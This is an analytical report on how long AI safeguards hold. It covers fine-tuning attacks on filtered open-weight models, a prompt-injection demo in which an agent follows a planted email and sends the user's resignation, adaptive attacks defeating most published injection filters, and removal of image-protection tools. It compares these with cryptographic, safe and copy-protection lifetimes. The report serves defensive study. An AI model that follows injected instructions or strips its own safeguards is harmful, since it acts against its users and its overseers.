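The result is the most encouraging in this field, but 10,000 steps is still a small attack. Its 300 million tokens are about 0.05% of the 550 billion used in the models' original training. An attacker could use ten times as much text and still do only about 0.5% as much training as the original developers did. The models were also small, with 6.9 billion parameters, and O'Brien and colleagues did not train them to match the best models of their size. A much larger model might infer some of what the filter removed.

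Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information that someone supplies. When O'Brien and colleagues put the missing facts in the prompt, as a search tool might, the filtered models could use them. Adding another safeguard helped, but no combination of safeguards they tested withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied information.

A developer can therefore claim that the weights lack certain knowledge at release, and this will stay true of the original file however good attackers' tools become. It's much harder to say how long the lack of that knowledge will keep an attacker from causing harm, because that depends on what the attacker can find elsewhere and how well the model can use it.

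### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI tried a related approach on a far larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, before publishing its weights. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company noticed the model's hacking ability growing as training continued. Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training data and to security tasks among those the model practised on. For the public release, it removed both but kept the general programming tasks.

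It then tested whether the model could write working attacks on recently disclosed flaws in real software, with three attempts at each task. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the company's results:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
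| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% |

The comparison is valuable because few developers publish results with and without a safeguard. Removing security material doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. Even so, the new model gained 48 points over its predecessor, compared with the 57 it would have gained without the cuts. Hacking draws on many of the same skills as ordinary programming, so removing security material may do less here than removing biology texts did in *Deep Ignorance*. The cuts also came late. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a further-trained version of K3, and K3 already had some hacking ability.

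Users' safety also cannot depend on the model refusing. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits when the British and American institutes tested it. K3's limited ability protected people more than its refusals did, and K3.1 Pro is much more capable.

Moonshot said it aimed only to keep open weights from pushing the limits of what AI can do in hacking, and that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. That comparison favors Moonshot, because attackers can use closed models only through safeguards. The rival open model is a better baseline. By Moonshot's figures, the cuts took K3.1 Pro from better than that model at hacking to worse. On this one test, then, the cuts kept the release from giving attackers much that they couldn't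 already download.

That claim needs no end date, because the tools available to attackers will only improve. A claim that the cuts keep a dangerous ability out of attackers' hands would soon stop being true. UK AISI and CAISI give K3's release date as 16 July, 99 days before K3.1 Pro. If Moonshot's models had improved steadily over that time, the 9.5 points it removed would represent about 16 days of progress. Progress comes in jumps, and gains near the top of a percentage scale may be harder, so the true delay could be several times longer, though probably still only weeks or a few months. An attacker could also try to train the missing skills back in, and the uncut version shows that the same base model can reach 90.5%.

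### Is "resists N steps" worth claiming?

Qi and colleagues think a limited claim can be useful if the developer states its limits clearly. They point out that testers certify some safes to withstand an expert with common tools for 15 minutes, and nobody takes this to mean the safe is impossible to open. A figure given in training steps lets researchers compare methods, and others can prove it wrong. It also helps companies that might weaken the safeguards by accident when they fine-tune a model on their own customer records. A safeguard that survives 1,000 steps would hold if the company trains for fewer.

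Attackers, however, choose the number of steps after the developer has published the weights. Zloczower and colleagues cite an older rule from research on attacks against machine learning, that there are few realistic situations in which an attacker can make 100 attempts at improving an attack but not 1,000. At two cents a step, going from 500 steps to 10,000 raises the cost from $10 to $200. Clymer and colleagues' imaginary novice has a budget of just under $30,000, so $200 is less than 1% of it.

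Large models could change this. K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. If the cost grew in proportion, 10,000 steps would cost about $80,000, more than the novice could pay. But K3 uses only some of its parameters for each token, so the cost could be far lower. The number of steps needed may also change with model size, though the forum poster knew of no rigorous study of how. In any case, the novice could wait for someone with more money to do the work and share the result.

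So the claim is useful for comparing safeguards and for protecting well-meaning users, but it is little help in predicting how long a safeguard will stop a determined attacker. It is also imprecise, because the number of examples in a step varies. Some of the attacks that Qi and colleagues ran took 1,000 steps with 64 examples each, or 64,000 in total. The attack in *A Few Steps Further* took 3,375 steps but, with eight examples each, used only 27,000. A developer who reports steps should therefore also report the amount of data and the cost in dollars.

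Publishing the whole curve of harmfulness against cost, next to the curve for an undefended model, would be even better. *TamperTest*, a testing framework, already measures models throughout fine-tuning, not just before and after. But even a full curve covers only one kind of attack. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that people who run a model themselves may be able to bypass its safeguards without any training, and at much lower cost.

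A more cautious developer could assume that someone will eventually remove the safeguards and measure what the model can do without them. If the model without safeguards gives attackers no uplift, the decision to release it doesn't depend on how long the safeguards last. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no sign in public documents that leading open-weight developers were thoroughly testing their models with the safeguards removed.

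## Commercial filters and image-protection tools

A company that builds a product on somebody else's model can add its own protection by buying a prompt filter, a classifier that works alongside any model and is also sold as a guardrail or an AI firewall. It can also choose a model trained to resist manipulation. Artists who worry that AI developers will train models on their pictures can download free tools that alter an image before they post it. People who sell or publish commercial protections usually describe them by the share of attacks stopped in a test.

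### Prompt injection and OpenAI's figures

Prompt injection hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email or a web page. The victim is usually the agent's own user. In a demonstration from OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a user asked the agent in the company's Atlas browser to draft an out-of-office reply. The agent instead followed instructions in a planted email in the inbox and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive.

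OpenAI has since published figures for how well its models resist such attacks. The first below comes from *GPT‑Red* (2026), a post about an automated red-teamer of that name, and the other two come from the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

| Claim | Attacker | Test set | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of direct injections | GPT-Red | OpenAI's own scenarios | July 2026 |
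| GPT-6 Astra resists 99.79% of indirect injections | GPT-Red | OpenAI's own scenarios | September 2026 |
| Attacks on GPT-6 Astra succeed 8.5% of the time within 15 attempts | Attacks from Gray Swan's competitions | 1,810 attacks that Gray Swan selected | September 2026 |

Each claim names an attacker and a test set, and each has a publication date. None has an expiry date.

The smallest figure, 0.05%, is for direct injections, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions. It doesn't cover indirect attacks, such as instructions hidden in an email. OpenAI reported that Astra's predecessor resisted 96.23% of those, a failure rate of 3.77%. That is about 75 times as high, although the two tests may differ in difficulty.

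OpenAI had also used GPT-Red to generate attacks while training GPT-5.6, so the model was later tested with the same attack generator it had been trained against. Outside attacks were more successful, with those in Gray Swan's set succeeding against GPT-5.6 Sol 27% of the time within 15 attempts. Astra's 8.5% is a large improvement, and it is the most informative figure in the table because the attacks came from outside OpenAI.

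### From a detection rate to a lifetime

Estimating how long a filter will hold requires the number of attacks per day as well as its detection rate. Suppose a filter stops 99.79% of injections and attackers plant 10,000 a day in the mail and web pages that its customers' agents read. About 21 get through each day, the first after a little over an hour on average. If attackers plant only ten a day, the first success takes about seven weeks on average.

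That calculation assumes that attempts are independent, which can be badly wrong. VentureBeat reports figures from a system card that Anthropic published in February 2026. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, 86% of attackers would succeed within ten tries and nearly all within 200. The measured rate after 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Some targets probably fail after a few attempts while others withstand nearly all of them, so nobody could have calculated the 200-attempt rates from the single-attempt rate. Anthropic's results by number of attempts are therefore more useful to a buyer than a more precise single percentage would be.

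The rate also depends on who is attacking. OpenAI rebuilt the scenarios from a large public competition (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) and compared human attackers with GPT-Red against the same model, GPT-5.1. The humans succeeded in 13% of scenarios and GPT-Red in 84%. OpenAI has not released GPT-Red and used an enormous amount of computing power to train it, so few criminals could build an equivalent today.

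Automated attackers also help defenders. An early version of GPT-Red discovered a class of direct injections that worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1, and OpenAI says they now work less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. Tests also become less useful as models improve. In September OpenAI dropped two older prompt-injection tests because its recent models had saturated them. A high score on either would still be accurate but would no longer help a buyer choose between those models.

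### Old prompts and new ones

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten downloadable filters, including models from Meta, Google, IBM and Alibaba. Of the 1,445 test prompts, 1,300 came from public collections and 145 were new. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the best overall score. It correctly classified 91.0% of the public prompts, but only 33.8% of the new ones.

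The different mix of prompts in the two sets doesn't explain the drop. About 500 of the public prompts were harmless, compared with only ten of the new ones, but the study's totals imply that Qwen3Guard caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts and at most 36% of the harmful new ones.

The drop may have occurred because the filter's developers had trained it on the public prompts or very similar ones, which Young suspects but can't prove. The new prompts were also subtler, and Young wrote them in styles expected to succeed. There were only 145 new prompts, so the margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way, much smaller than the 57-point drop.

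Qwen3Guard had not decayed between the two scores, and it would presumably have done just as badly on such prompts on the day Alibaba released it. Some apparent decay in safeguards may therefore be a weakness that an easy test missed at the start.

Young suggests that buyers who expect new attacks might prefer a filter with a smaller drop, such as IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, which went from 56.2% to 49.7%. This advice is doubtful if it means accepting a lower overall score. The IBM model gave the right verdict on only about half of the harmful prompts, old or new. In 11.1% of cases, it answered the prompt like a chatbot instead of judging it. NVIDIA's filter did the same in 13.6% of its responses, and some of these answers contained material that a filter should block.

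The study covers only downloadable filters because the terms of service of commercial filters restrict this kind of testing. These restrictions are one reason buyers struggle to tell good protection from bad.

### Attackers who adapt

A test with new prompts still uses a fixed list, while a real attacker looks at what failed and tries something else. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences against attackers who adapted in this way. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

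MetaSecAlign, a training method, let through 2% of a fixed set of attacks but 96% of adaptive ones. Among the filters, attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against Protect AI's detector, Meta's PromptGuard and Google's commercial product Model Armor. PIGuard did best, with 71% of attacks succeeding.

These attackers had advantages that many real attackers lack. The automated attack on the filters received each filter's confidence score as feedback, and Nasr and colleagues assumed ample computing power. A competition with more than 500 human participants partly addresses this concern, because people with limited information about the systems still produced 123 successful injections against the filters at their strictest setting.

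The results don't show how long a defence will last either. Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence worked, and deliberately did not study how hard it was to break. A filter that lets through nine attacks in ten after a month of expert work could still be worth buying, and they agree that filters can stop unsophisticated attackers. But their work undermines any forecast that starts from a near-zero score on a fixed list of attacks.

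One of the twelve, MELON, relies partly on attackers not knowing how it checks for injections. Attacks succeeded 76% of the time without that knowledge and 95% with it. A paper describes the method, so any protection from secrecy would last only until an attacker read it.

### "Unlikely to ever be fully solved"

Some experts doubt that anyone can stop prompt injection completely. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), set out the reasons in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025.

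SQL injection is an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a command in the database behind it. Programmers can prevent it by marking which part of a query is a command and which is data, so that the database never runs data as a command. A language model has no such division. It receives its instructions and any email it is reading as one stream of text, and predicts what comes next. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" the way SQL injection can be, and warns buyers about products that claim to "stop" it.

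Two weeks later, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and compared it to scams. But it was more hopeful than David C, and expected to find many attacks before outsiders did, train its models against them, and keep making attacks harder. David C put more weight on limiting the damage, and wrote that a task may be a bad use for a language model if the organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk.

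By March 2026 OpenAI had moved closer to this view. Its *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) explains that filters usually miss fully developed attacks, because spotting one is as hard as spotting a lie, often without the necessary context. It recommends building systems in which a manipulated agent can do little harm. For example, when ChatGPT is about to send a third party something it learned in a conversation, a separate check either asks the user first or blocks the transfer. *Beyond guardrails*, from the software company Red Hat, calls filters "at best a safety net" for known attacks. It adds that a filter as powerful as the model it guards would make every request slower and more expensive.

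The NCSC kept to its position in August 2026, when it urged organisations to isolate AI agents from other systems, supervise them and restrict their access (Mascellino, 2026, *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*). SC Media UK's *UK NCSC urges caution with autonomous AI agents* reports that the advice also includes not relying solely on built-in safeguards. OpenAI's latest models are much harder to manipulate than those of December 2025, but manipulation still succeeds within 15 attempts in 8.5% of cases, so the problem is some way from solved.

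As a forecast, "never fully solved" gives no date, a weakness it shares with Anthropic's prediction that someone would eventually find a universal jailbreak.

The advice about limiting damage is more useful for claims about how long a safeguard will last. David C cites a rule from a discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model processing information from someone should have no more privileges than that person while it does so. An injection can't make an agent send a payment if the agent has no access to payments. That protection lasts as long as the restriction stays in place and the software enforcing it has no security hole. Better-written injections don't weaken it, so a seller could promise it for a year with more confidence than any detection rate, although the restricted agent can do less.

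### Glaze and Nightshade

The University of Chicago group that makes Glaze and Nightshade, two free tools for artists, was unusually open about how long the tools' protection might last. Glaze makes small changes to a picture so that an AI model trained on it learns the artist's style badly. Nightshade is meant to go further by corrupting what the model learns about the picture's subject.

*Glaze* (2023), the paper behind the first tool, reports that the tool withstood the smoothing attacks and the imitation method its makers tried. But it describes being "future-proof" as an inherent challenge for such a system, because a later countermeasure could overcome the protection and expose pictures that artists had already treated and posted. Imitators could also copy a style from older, untreated pictures.

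The warning came true quickly. The makers released Glaze in March 2023, and by December another team had built IMPRESS, a method for removing the protection. In *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* (2023), the makers disputed how well IMPRESS worked, particularly for artists who were not already famous. They later released Glaze 2.1 in response to further attacks, but by September 2024 *GLEAN* (2024) had reported promising results in removing the protection from that version too.

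Glaze first held for under nine months if we accept the IMPRESS results, or somewhat longer, until the attacks that led to version 2.1, if we accept its makers' reply. Either way, the update couldn't protect pictures that someone had already copied, so artists are in much the same position as the developers of open-weight models.

Nightshade's protection lasted about a year and a half after its release as an app in January 2024. At the USENIX Security conference in August 2025, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues presented LightShed, which identified pictures treated with Nightshade with 99.98% accuracy and could then remove the changes. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, a 2025 paper by other researchers, describes using LightShed as a ready-made tool, with its original settings, on pictures treated with Glaze, Nightshade or both.

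*Nightshade* (2023) argues that if AI companies could detect treated pictures, they would leave them out of training, which is what many artists want anyway. That argument works against a tool that only detects treated pictures, but if the tool also cleans them, a company could train on them after all. The paper's point that any countermeasure has to cope with millions or billions of images has held up better. LightShed shows that cleaning is possible, but not that AI companies do it.

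Shawn Shan, who led the work on both tools, told MIT Technology Review in July 2025 that they still served as a deterrent. On this view, the aim is to create enough obstacles that companies find it easier to deal with artists. The magazine noted that, before work on LightShed began, Nightshade's website already carried a warning that the tool was not future-proof. The makers deserve credit for this, since many sellers of filters offer no such warning. But artists deciding whether to post a portfolio could not tell from the warning whether to expect six months of protection or ten years.

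### Detection claims before the Federal Trade Commission

The U.S. Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, may take action against a company that overstates what its product detects. Three recent cases involved AI products that classify inputs, as a prompt filter does. All three ended in settlements, so the evidence below consists of FTC allegations that no court tested.

Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC's complaint of April 2025, the company had trained the model mainly to classify academic writing, and independent tests on general text found it 53% accurate. Guessing would be 50% accurate on an even mixture of human and AI text. The FTC's order bars Workado from making claims about the tool's effectiveness without competent and reliable evidence, and requires it to keep that evidence and notify customers.

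Evolv Technologies sold AI-powered security scanners to hundreds of schools and claimed they would detect weapons while ignoring harmless belongings. In November 2024, the FTC alleged that the scanners had missed weapons, including a seven-inch knife that an attacker then used to stab a student, and had raised alarms over ordinary school items. Evolv had to stop making unsupported claims and let certain schools cancel their contracts.

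The third case is the closest to a claim about a safeguard because it concerned people trying to fool the system. IntelliVision advertised that no photo or video could trick its facial recognition software and that the software had no racial or gender bias. In December 2024 the FTC alleged that the company lacked adequate evidence for either claim. The settlement prohibits the company from misrepresenting either point and requires it to support future claims about accuracy with competent testing.

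The gap between Workado's 98% and 53% resembles the one between Qwen3Guard's 91.0% and 33.8%. In both cases, the higher score came from familiar material and was a poor guide to performance on the material buyers would meet. The FTC can act on such a gap when a seller advertises the higher number. None of the three companies had promised that its product would keep working until a particular date, so the cases didn't test a claim about duration. But the Workado order requires the company to have its evidence when it makes a claim. A seller under similar terms that left a two-year-old detection rate on its website might have to show that the figure still held.

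## Fields that publish lifetimes: cryptography, safes and copy protection

Unlike most sellers of AI filters, some older industries state how long protection should last. The US government publishes the year in which its agencies must stop using particular encryption keys. Laboratories rate safes by how many minutes they resist a break-in, and game publishers buy copy protection that only has to last for weeks.

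### How NIST puts a date on a key

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets the encryption rules for US federal agencies, and many companies follow them. It rates each method's security strength in bits. A strength of *n* bits means the best known attack takes about 2ⁿ steps, so each extra bit doubles the attacker's work.

A key for RSA, one of the most widely used methods, contains a large number that is the product of two secret primes. Anyone who can find the primes can break the key. The fastest published way to do this on an ordinary computer is the number field sieve, and the work it needs for a number *N* grows roughly as

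exp(1.923 · (ln N)^(1/3) · (ln ln N)^(2/3))

The work needed to break an RSA key grows much more slowly than the number of possible keys, so RSA keys have to be long. NIST rates a 1,024-bit RSA key at 80 bits of strength, a 2,048-bit key at 112 and a 3,072-bit key at 128.

It then sets dates for the key strengths. According to a copy of its timetable, *NIST Security Strength Time Frames* (2012), keys of 80 bits were acceptable through 2010, deprecated from 2011 to 2013 and disallowed from 2014. Deprecated means that users may keep using the keys but accept some risk. After 80-bit keys were disallowed, an agency could still use one to read old files but not to protect new ones. Keys of 112 bits were allowed until the end of 2030, and those of 128 bits had no end date.

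Such a date depends on a forecast of computing power. If a key is *m* bits stronger than what attackers can break today, and the computing available to them doubles every *D* years, the margin lasts *m · D* years. With a doubling every 18 months, a 20-bit margin lasts 30 years. The date also assumes that nobody finds a much better method of attack. A method that was a million times faster would remove those 20 bits at once, and the formula can't predict when someone might find one. NIST mentions both algorithm breaks and more powerful computing as reasons users may have to change their cryptography.

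The date must also come long before the expected break, because attackers can store encrypted messages now and read them later. Earlier transitions took 10 to 20 years, according to NIST (Pogorelec, 2026, *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption*). If a hospital needs ten years to replace its encryption, and its records must stay secret for another twenty, it has to start thirty years before anyone can break the old method.

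Individual keys have much shorter lives than the methods that use them. NIST's *Recommendation for Key Management* suggests one to three years for a private key that signs documents, and a day or a week for a key that encrypts very large numbers of other keys. These limits reduce what an attacker gains from any one key, but they don't predict when someone will break it. An AI developer could also replace its classifiers on a schedule, but the benefit would probably be smaller, because a jailbreak that beats one classifier may also beat the next, whereas an attacker has to start over with each new key.

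### The dates meet 2026

The public record for factoring an RSA challenge number had stood at 829 bits since February 2020. On 3 September 2026, Eric Lu factored the 862-bit RSA-260, according to PrimePages' *50286...78379 (130-digits)* (2026). Cook calculates in *New RSA number factored* that a key of this length has about 74 bits of strength. Sixteen days after Lu's result, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored the 896-bit RSA-896 with Claude's help, as PostQuantum.com reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*. In both cases, AI coding agents had adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics chips.

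These records fit the old forecast well. By the formula above, an 896-bit number takes about seven times as much work to factor as an 829-bit number, so the work doubled fewer than three times in six and a half years. Compared with the 896-bit number, a 1,024-bit key would take about 30 times as much work, and a 2,048-bit key more than 30 billion times as much.

NIST's ban on new uses of RSA-1024 therefore came more than twelve years before the public factoring record got near 1,024 bits, although intelligence agencies may be ahead of that record. Weis said that many organisations with large fleets of data-centre chips could now threaten 1,024-bit keys. Some of the files that people encrypted in 2013 still have to be secret today, so a twelve-year margin is not necessarily overcautious.

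The date for disallowing 112-bit keys has moved more than once. AQtive Guard's *Cryptographic keylengths* (2025) shows that NIST's 2020 guidance planned to disallow them from 2031. NIST later proposed deprecating them after 2030 and disallowing them only after 2035. Its reason, reproduced in a document from the energy standards board NAESB, was that users would have to move to quantum-resistant methods in the same years anyway. A large enough quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, another common method, at any key size in use.

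In October 2026, NIST published its final plan, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026). *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that the plan deprecates RSA and elliptic curves of every approved size after 2030, and *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that it disallows them after 2035. An executive order in June had already moved the federal deadline for completing the change from 2035 to 2030, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026).

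The October timetable was 37 days old when NIST announced plans to revise it. On 2 December, the NSA (the US signals intelligence agency) and two other government bodies disclosed that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The next day, NIST (2026) urged organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their move to post-quantum methods. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that NIST also called for a reassessment of how long the older methods would remain adequate and promised a more aggressive timetable.

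In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed that each had found cryptographic weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They didn't name the affected algorithms. They wrote that the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed", but are no immediate threat to the public and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Even so, both companies now plan to replace their own encryption by the end of June 2027, which had been several years away.

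| Strength | Example | End date that NIST published | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 bits | RSA-1024 | No new uses from 2014 | The date held: the public record is 896 bits |
| 112 bits | RSA-2048 | From 2031, later moved to after 2035 | No public break, but NIST is revising the date |
| 128 bits | 256-bit elliptic curves | None in 2012, later set at after 2035 | Unconfirmed reports of a weakness, and NIST is revising the date |

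The reports in the last row come from cryptographers and have no official confirmation. Soghoian says that Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the NSA's guidance that the discovery may be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. Bruce Schneier heard from a source he considers reliable that someone had broken one such curve, P-256. Cryptographers call a method broken once any attack beats its stated strength, even if the attack would take far too much computation to carry out. Even so, if the reports are right, NIST had the order wrong when it rated P-256 as stronger than RSA-2048 and originally gave it the longer life.

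NIST had allowed for faster computers and had been planning for quantum computers for years, but it did not allow for AI systems that find new mathematics within months when it set its dates. If a weakness was always there, the keys were never as strong as their rating. Similarly, Alibaba's prompt filter was probably as weak against new prompts on the day of its release as it was later.

The replacements are also open to unexpected attacks. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. According to Otto, later work by the company weakened the mathematics behind two of NIST's new standards. Anthropic said this work did not break the standards in practice but left the company "somewhat less confident" in them over the long run. NIST assessed Anthropic's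 published results and remains confident in its standards. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), argues that the middle of a transition is the ideal time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the schemes that survive will deserve more trust.

Nobody can score NIST's dates for calibration, because they come without probabilities. The events of December would be compatible with good forecasting if NIST had privately put the chance of a mathematical surprise before 2031 at 10%, but they would be strong evidence of overconfidence if it had put the chance at one in a thousand.

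### Minutes for a safe

UL, formerly Underwriters Laboratories, rates burglary-resistant safes by having its staff attack them. A safe with a TL-15 rating has withstood 15 minutes of attack on its door and front face with common hand tools, drills and other portable power tools. For TL-30, UL doubles the time and adds cutting wheels and power saws. The safe fails if the testers open the door or make a hole of about six square inches. Other ratings cover torches and explosives, or attacks on all six sides.

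The test clock runs only while a tool is working on the safe, so a burglar who stops to rest or change a drill bit will need longer than the rated time. The testers are also skilled and know the design, which makes the rating a conservative estimate of how long an ordinary burglar would need.

A rating in minutes is useful because the owner can compare it with other times. If an alarm goes off at the start of the attack and the police arrive ten minutes later, a TL-15 safe should still be shut. If they take an hour, the owner needs a stronger safe or a guard. Anthropic's plan for Fable 5 depended on the same comparison, but the company published neither time.

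UK AISI's figure of 7 hours for a universal jailbreak is similar to a safe rating, since it measures how long specialists needed. The big difference is that a burglar who has opened one TL-15 safe must spend the time again on the next, even if it is the same model, while anyone can use a published universal jailbreak without spending the 7 hours, until the developer repairs the safeguard.

A safe's label also reflects the tools UL used when it tested the safe. Portable tools have become more powerful over the decades, but an old safe keeps its old label. The rating gives a precise number of minutes, but a buyer can't tell from it how many years that number will remain accurate.

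### Weeks for a game

Denuvo is software that publishers add to PC games to make them hard to copy. Often, someone eventually produces a crack, an altered version that runs without a purchase. Publishers still pay for Denuvo because most games earn much of their money soon after release. Even if the protection fails in the sixth month, it may have lasted long enough to protect those early sales.

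William Volckmann's *Revenue effects of Denuvo digital rights management on PC video games* (2025) estimates how a crack affects the revenue of a game protected by Denuvo. The study covers 86 Denuvo games released on Steam, the largest online shop for PC games, between September 2014 and the end of 2022. Crackers broke the protection on some almost at once, while others were still intact after 12 weeks. Publishers rarely release sales figures, so Volckmann estimated weekly changes in revenue from new customer reviews and numbers of active players. The study then compares revenue after a crack with what the game would probably have earned if the protection had held.

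A crack in the first week cost a game about 20% of its total revenue on average. When the protection lasted at least 12 weeks, a crack cost almost nothing. Volckmann concludes that publishers have little reason to keep Denuvo in a game for more than about three months.

For a game that would otherwise earn $50 million, a first-week crack would therefore cost about $10 million, which the publisher can weigh against Denuvo's price. These figures are estimates from indirect data. Crackers also choose their targets, and if they start with the games that pirates want most, the average loss could be higher than the loss for a typical game. All 86 games had Denuvo, so the comparison also can't show how many customers avoid a game because it uses Denuvo.

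Volckmann could measure the value of protection in weeks because a publisher needs it only for a limited time. The need for a safeguard against AI misuse sometimes ends too. A developer could aim to make a safeguard against hacking last for the 4 to 7 months that open-weight models take to catch up, as a publisher aims for twelve weeks. It is much harder to see when the need for a safeguard against biological weapons would end, since a successful attack would be just as harmful three months later.

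### What AI safeguards lack

| | Cryptography | Safes | Copy protection | AI safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Bits of work, with a calendar date | Minutes of tool use | Weeks after release | Hours, attempts or dollars |
| Named adversary | Anyone with the best public methods and a forecast amount of computing | Skilled testers with listed tools | None named, in practice volunteer crackers | Often a novice or small team, sometimes only "malicious actors" |
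| Independent testing | Decades of public attacks by researchers | UL's laboratory | Crackers, whose successes are public | Government institutes, outside firms and bounties, often before release |
| Revision | NIST changes the dates | UL revises the standard, but old labels remain | New versions for later games | With a new classifier or model, often without a new test figure |

Copy protection has a record of how long its defenses last, though it looks the least rigorous of the three older fields in the table because nobody certifies how long Denuvo will last. Each game adds a release date and, if someone breaks the protection, the date of the crack. Volckmann used data from 86 games to estimate what each week of protection was worth. AI developers could build a similar record by publishing the date each safeguard went live and the date of each confirmed break.

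NIST has the most developed system for revising its published dates. In a draft of the next key-management guide, Barker and Barker (2025) removed the end dates and refer readers to a separate NIST publication on transitions, so NIST can revise a date without reissuing the guide. An agency that relies on a 112-bit key knows where to look for a change, whereas a hospital that relied on the safeguards Anthropic described in June had to notice an August blog post to learn of one.

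Even with better records, AI safeguards would still lack an agreed hard problem that attackers must solve. Everyone who attacks RSA has to solve much the same mathematical problem, unless they can steal the key or exploit a mistake in the software. Researchers can therefore test the problem itself, and each failure to solve it adds to confidence in every RSA key of that size. A classifier, by contrast, has to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, and people disagree about which requests are harmful. No formula gives the work needed to get past a classifier, so a tester who fails learns mainly about the version they tested.

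The events of December weaken this contrast a little, because a hard problem can turn out to be easier than everyone believed. Chris Hickman of the security company Keyfactor told Otto that the priority is now "crypto-agility", knowing where an organisation uses each method and being able to replace it. AI developers already depend on fast replacement. Repairing a hosted model stops a jailbreak from giving attackers new answers, whereas replacing a broken encryption method still leaves attackers able to read every message they have stored. Open-weight models are more like the stored messages, since nobody can take back the copies.

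AI safeguards also have a short history. Cryptographers have attacked RSA since the 1970s, and the factoring record of February 2020 stood for about six and a half years before anyone factored a number 10 digits longer. Anthropic first deployed its ASL-3 classifiers in May 2025 and has changed them several times since. Most published figures for breaking such a safeguard come from one test of one version, which is far too little to estimate how often surprises occur.

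Attackers' tools also improve within months. UK AISI measured a fortyfold increase in the attacker's work between two systems. A cryptographer would call that a little over 5 bits, or doublings, which is about the gap between the current factoring record and RSA-1024. If better tools halved the attacker's work every six months, the increase would be gone in less than three years, and if they halved it every two months, in less than one. Factoring an RSA-2048 key is about 35 bits harder than the record, so NIST could underestimate the speed of computers by a factor of a thousand and still have a margin of about 25 bits.

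## Disclosure norms and the incentives to overclaim

The public record of how long AI safeguards last has gaps because people who break them often publish nothing. A contract may forbid it, the details may help attackers, or the person who found the break may be an attacker. By contrast, someone who factors an RSA challenge number publishes the two primes, which anyone can check in seconds. Developers also have commercial reasons to make claims that are too vague to be proven wrong, and few laws yet push them to be more precise.

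### How software flaws become public

The software industry handles security flaws through a settled routine called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. A researcher who finds a flaw reports it privately to the company that makes the program. The company has a limited time to fix it, typically a few months, before the researcher publishes. The deadline matters because a company that could keep a flaw secret indefinitely would have less reason to fix it.

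A coordinator can help when a flaw affects several companies. The best known is CERT/CC, part of the Software Engineering Institute in the United States, which has taken reports since 1988. It contacts every affected company, arranges a common embargo and publishes an advisory once the fixes are released. Known flaws also get a number in a shared public catalogue.

Jailbreak reporting has few of these features, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) describe in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. Rich Barton-Cooper has found universal jailbreaks in several families of models. Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, which might gain from more outside testing, but both men have tried to report jailbreaks and know how developers respond.

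| | Software flaw | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Where to report it | The maker, or a coordinator such as CERT/CC | Bounties at OpenAI and Anthropic for weapons-related jailbreaks, but little elsewhere |
| Secrecy | An embargo of a few months | No end date under the bounty contracts |
| Who rates severity | Anyone, using a shared public standard | The developer, usually by a standard it doesn't publish |
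| If several makers are affected | The coordinator tells all of them | The finder may not be free to tell the others |
| Public record | A shared catalogue | No shared register |

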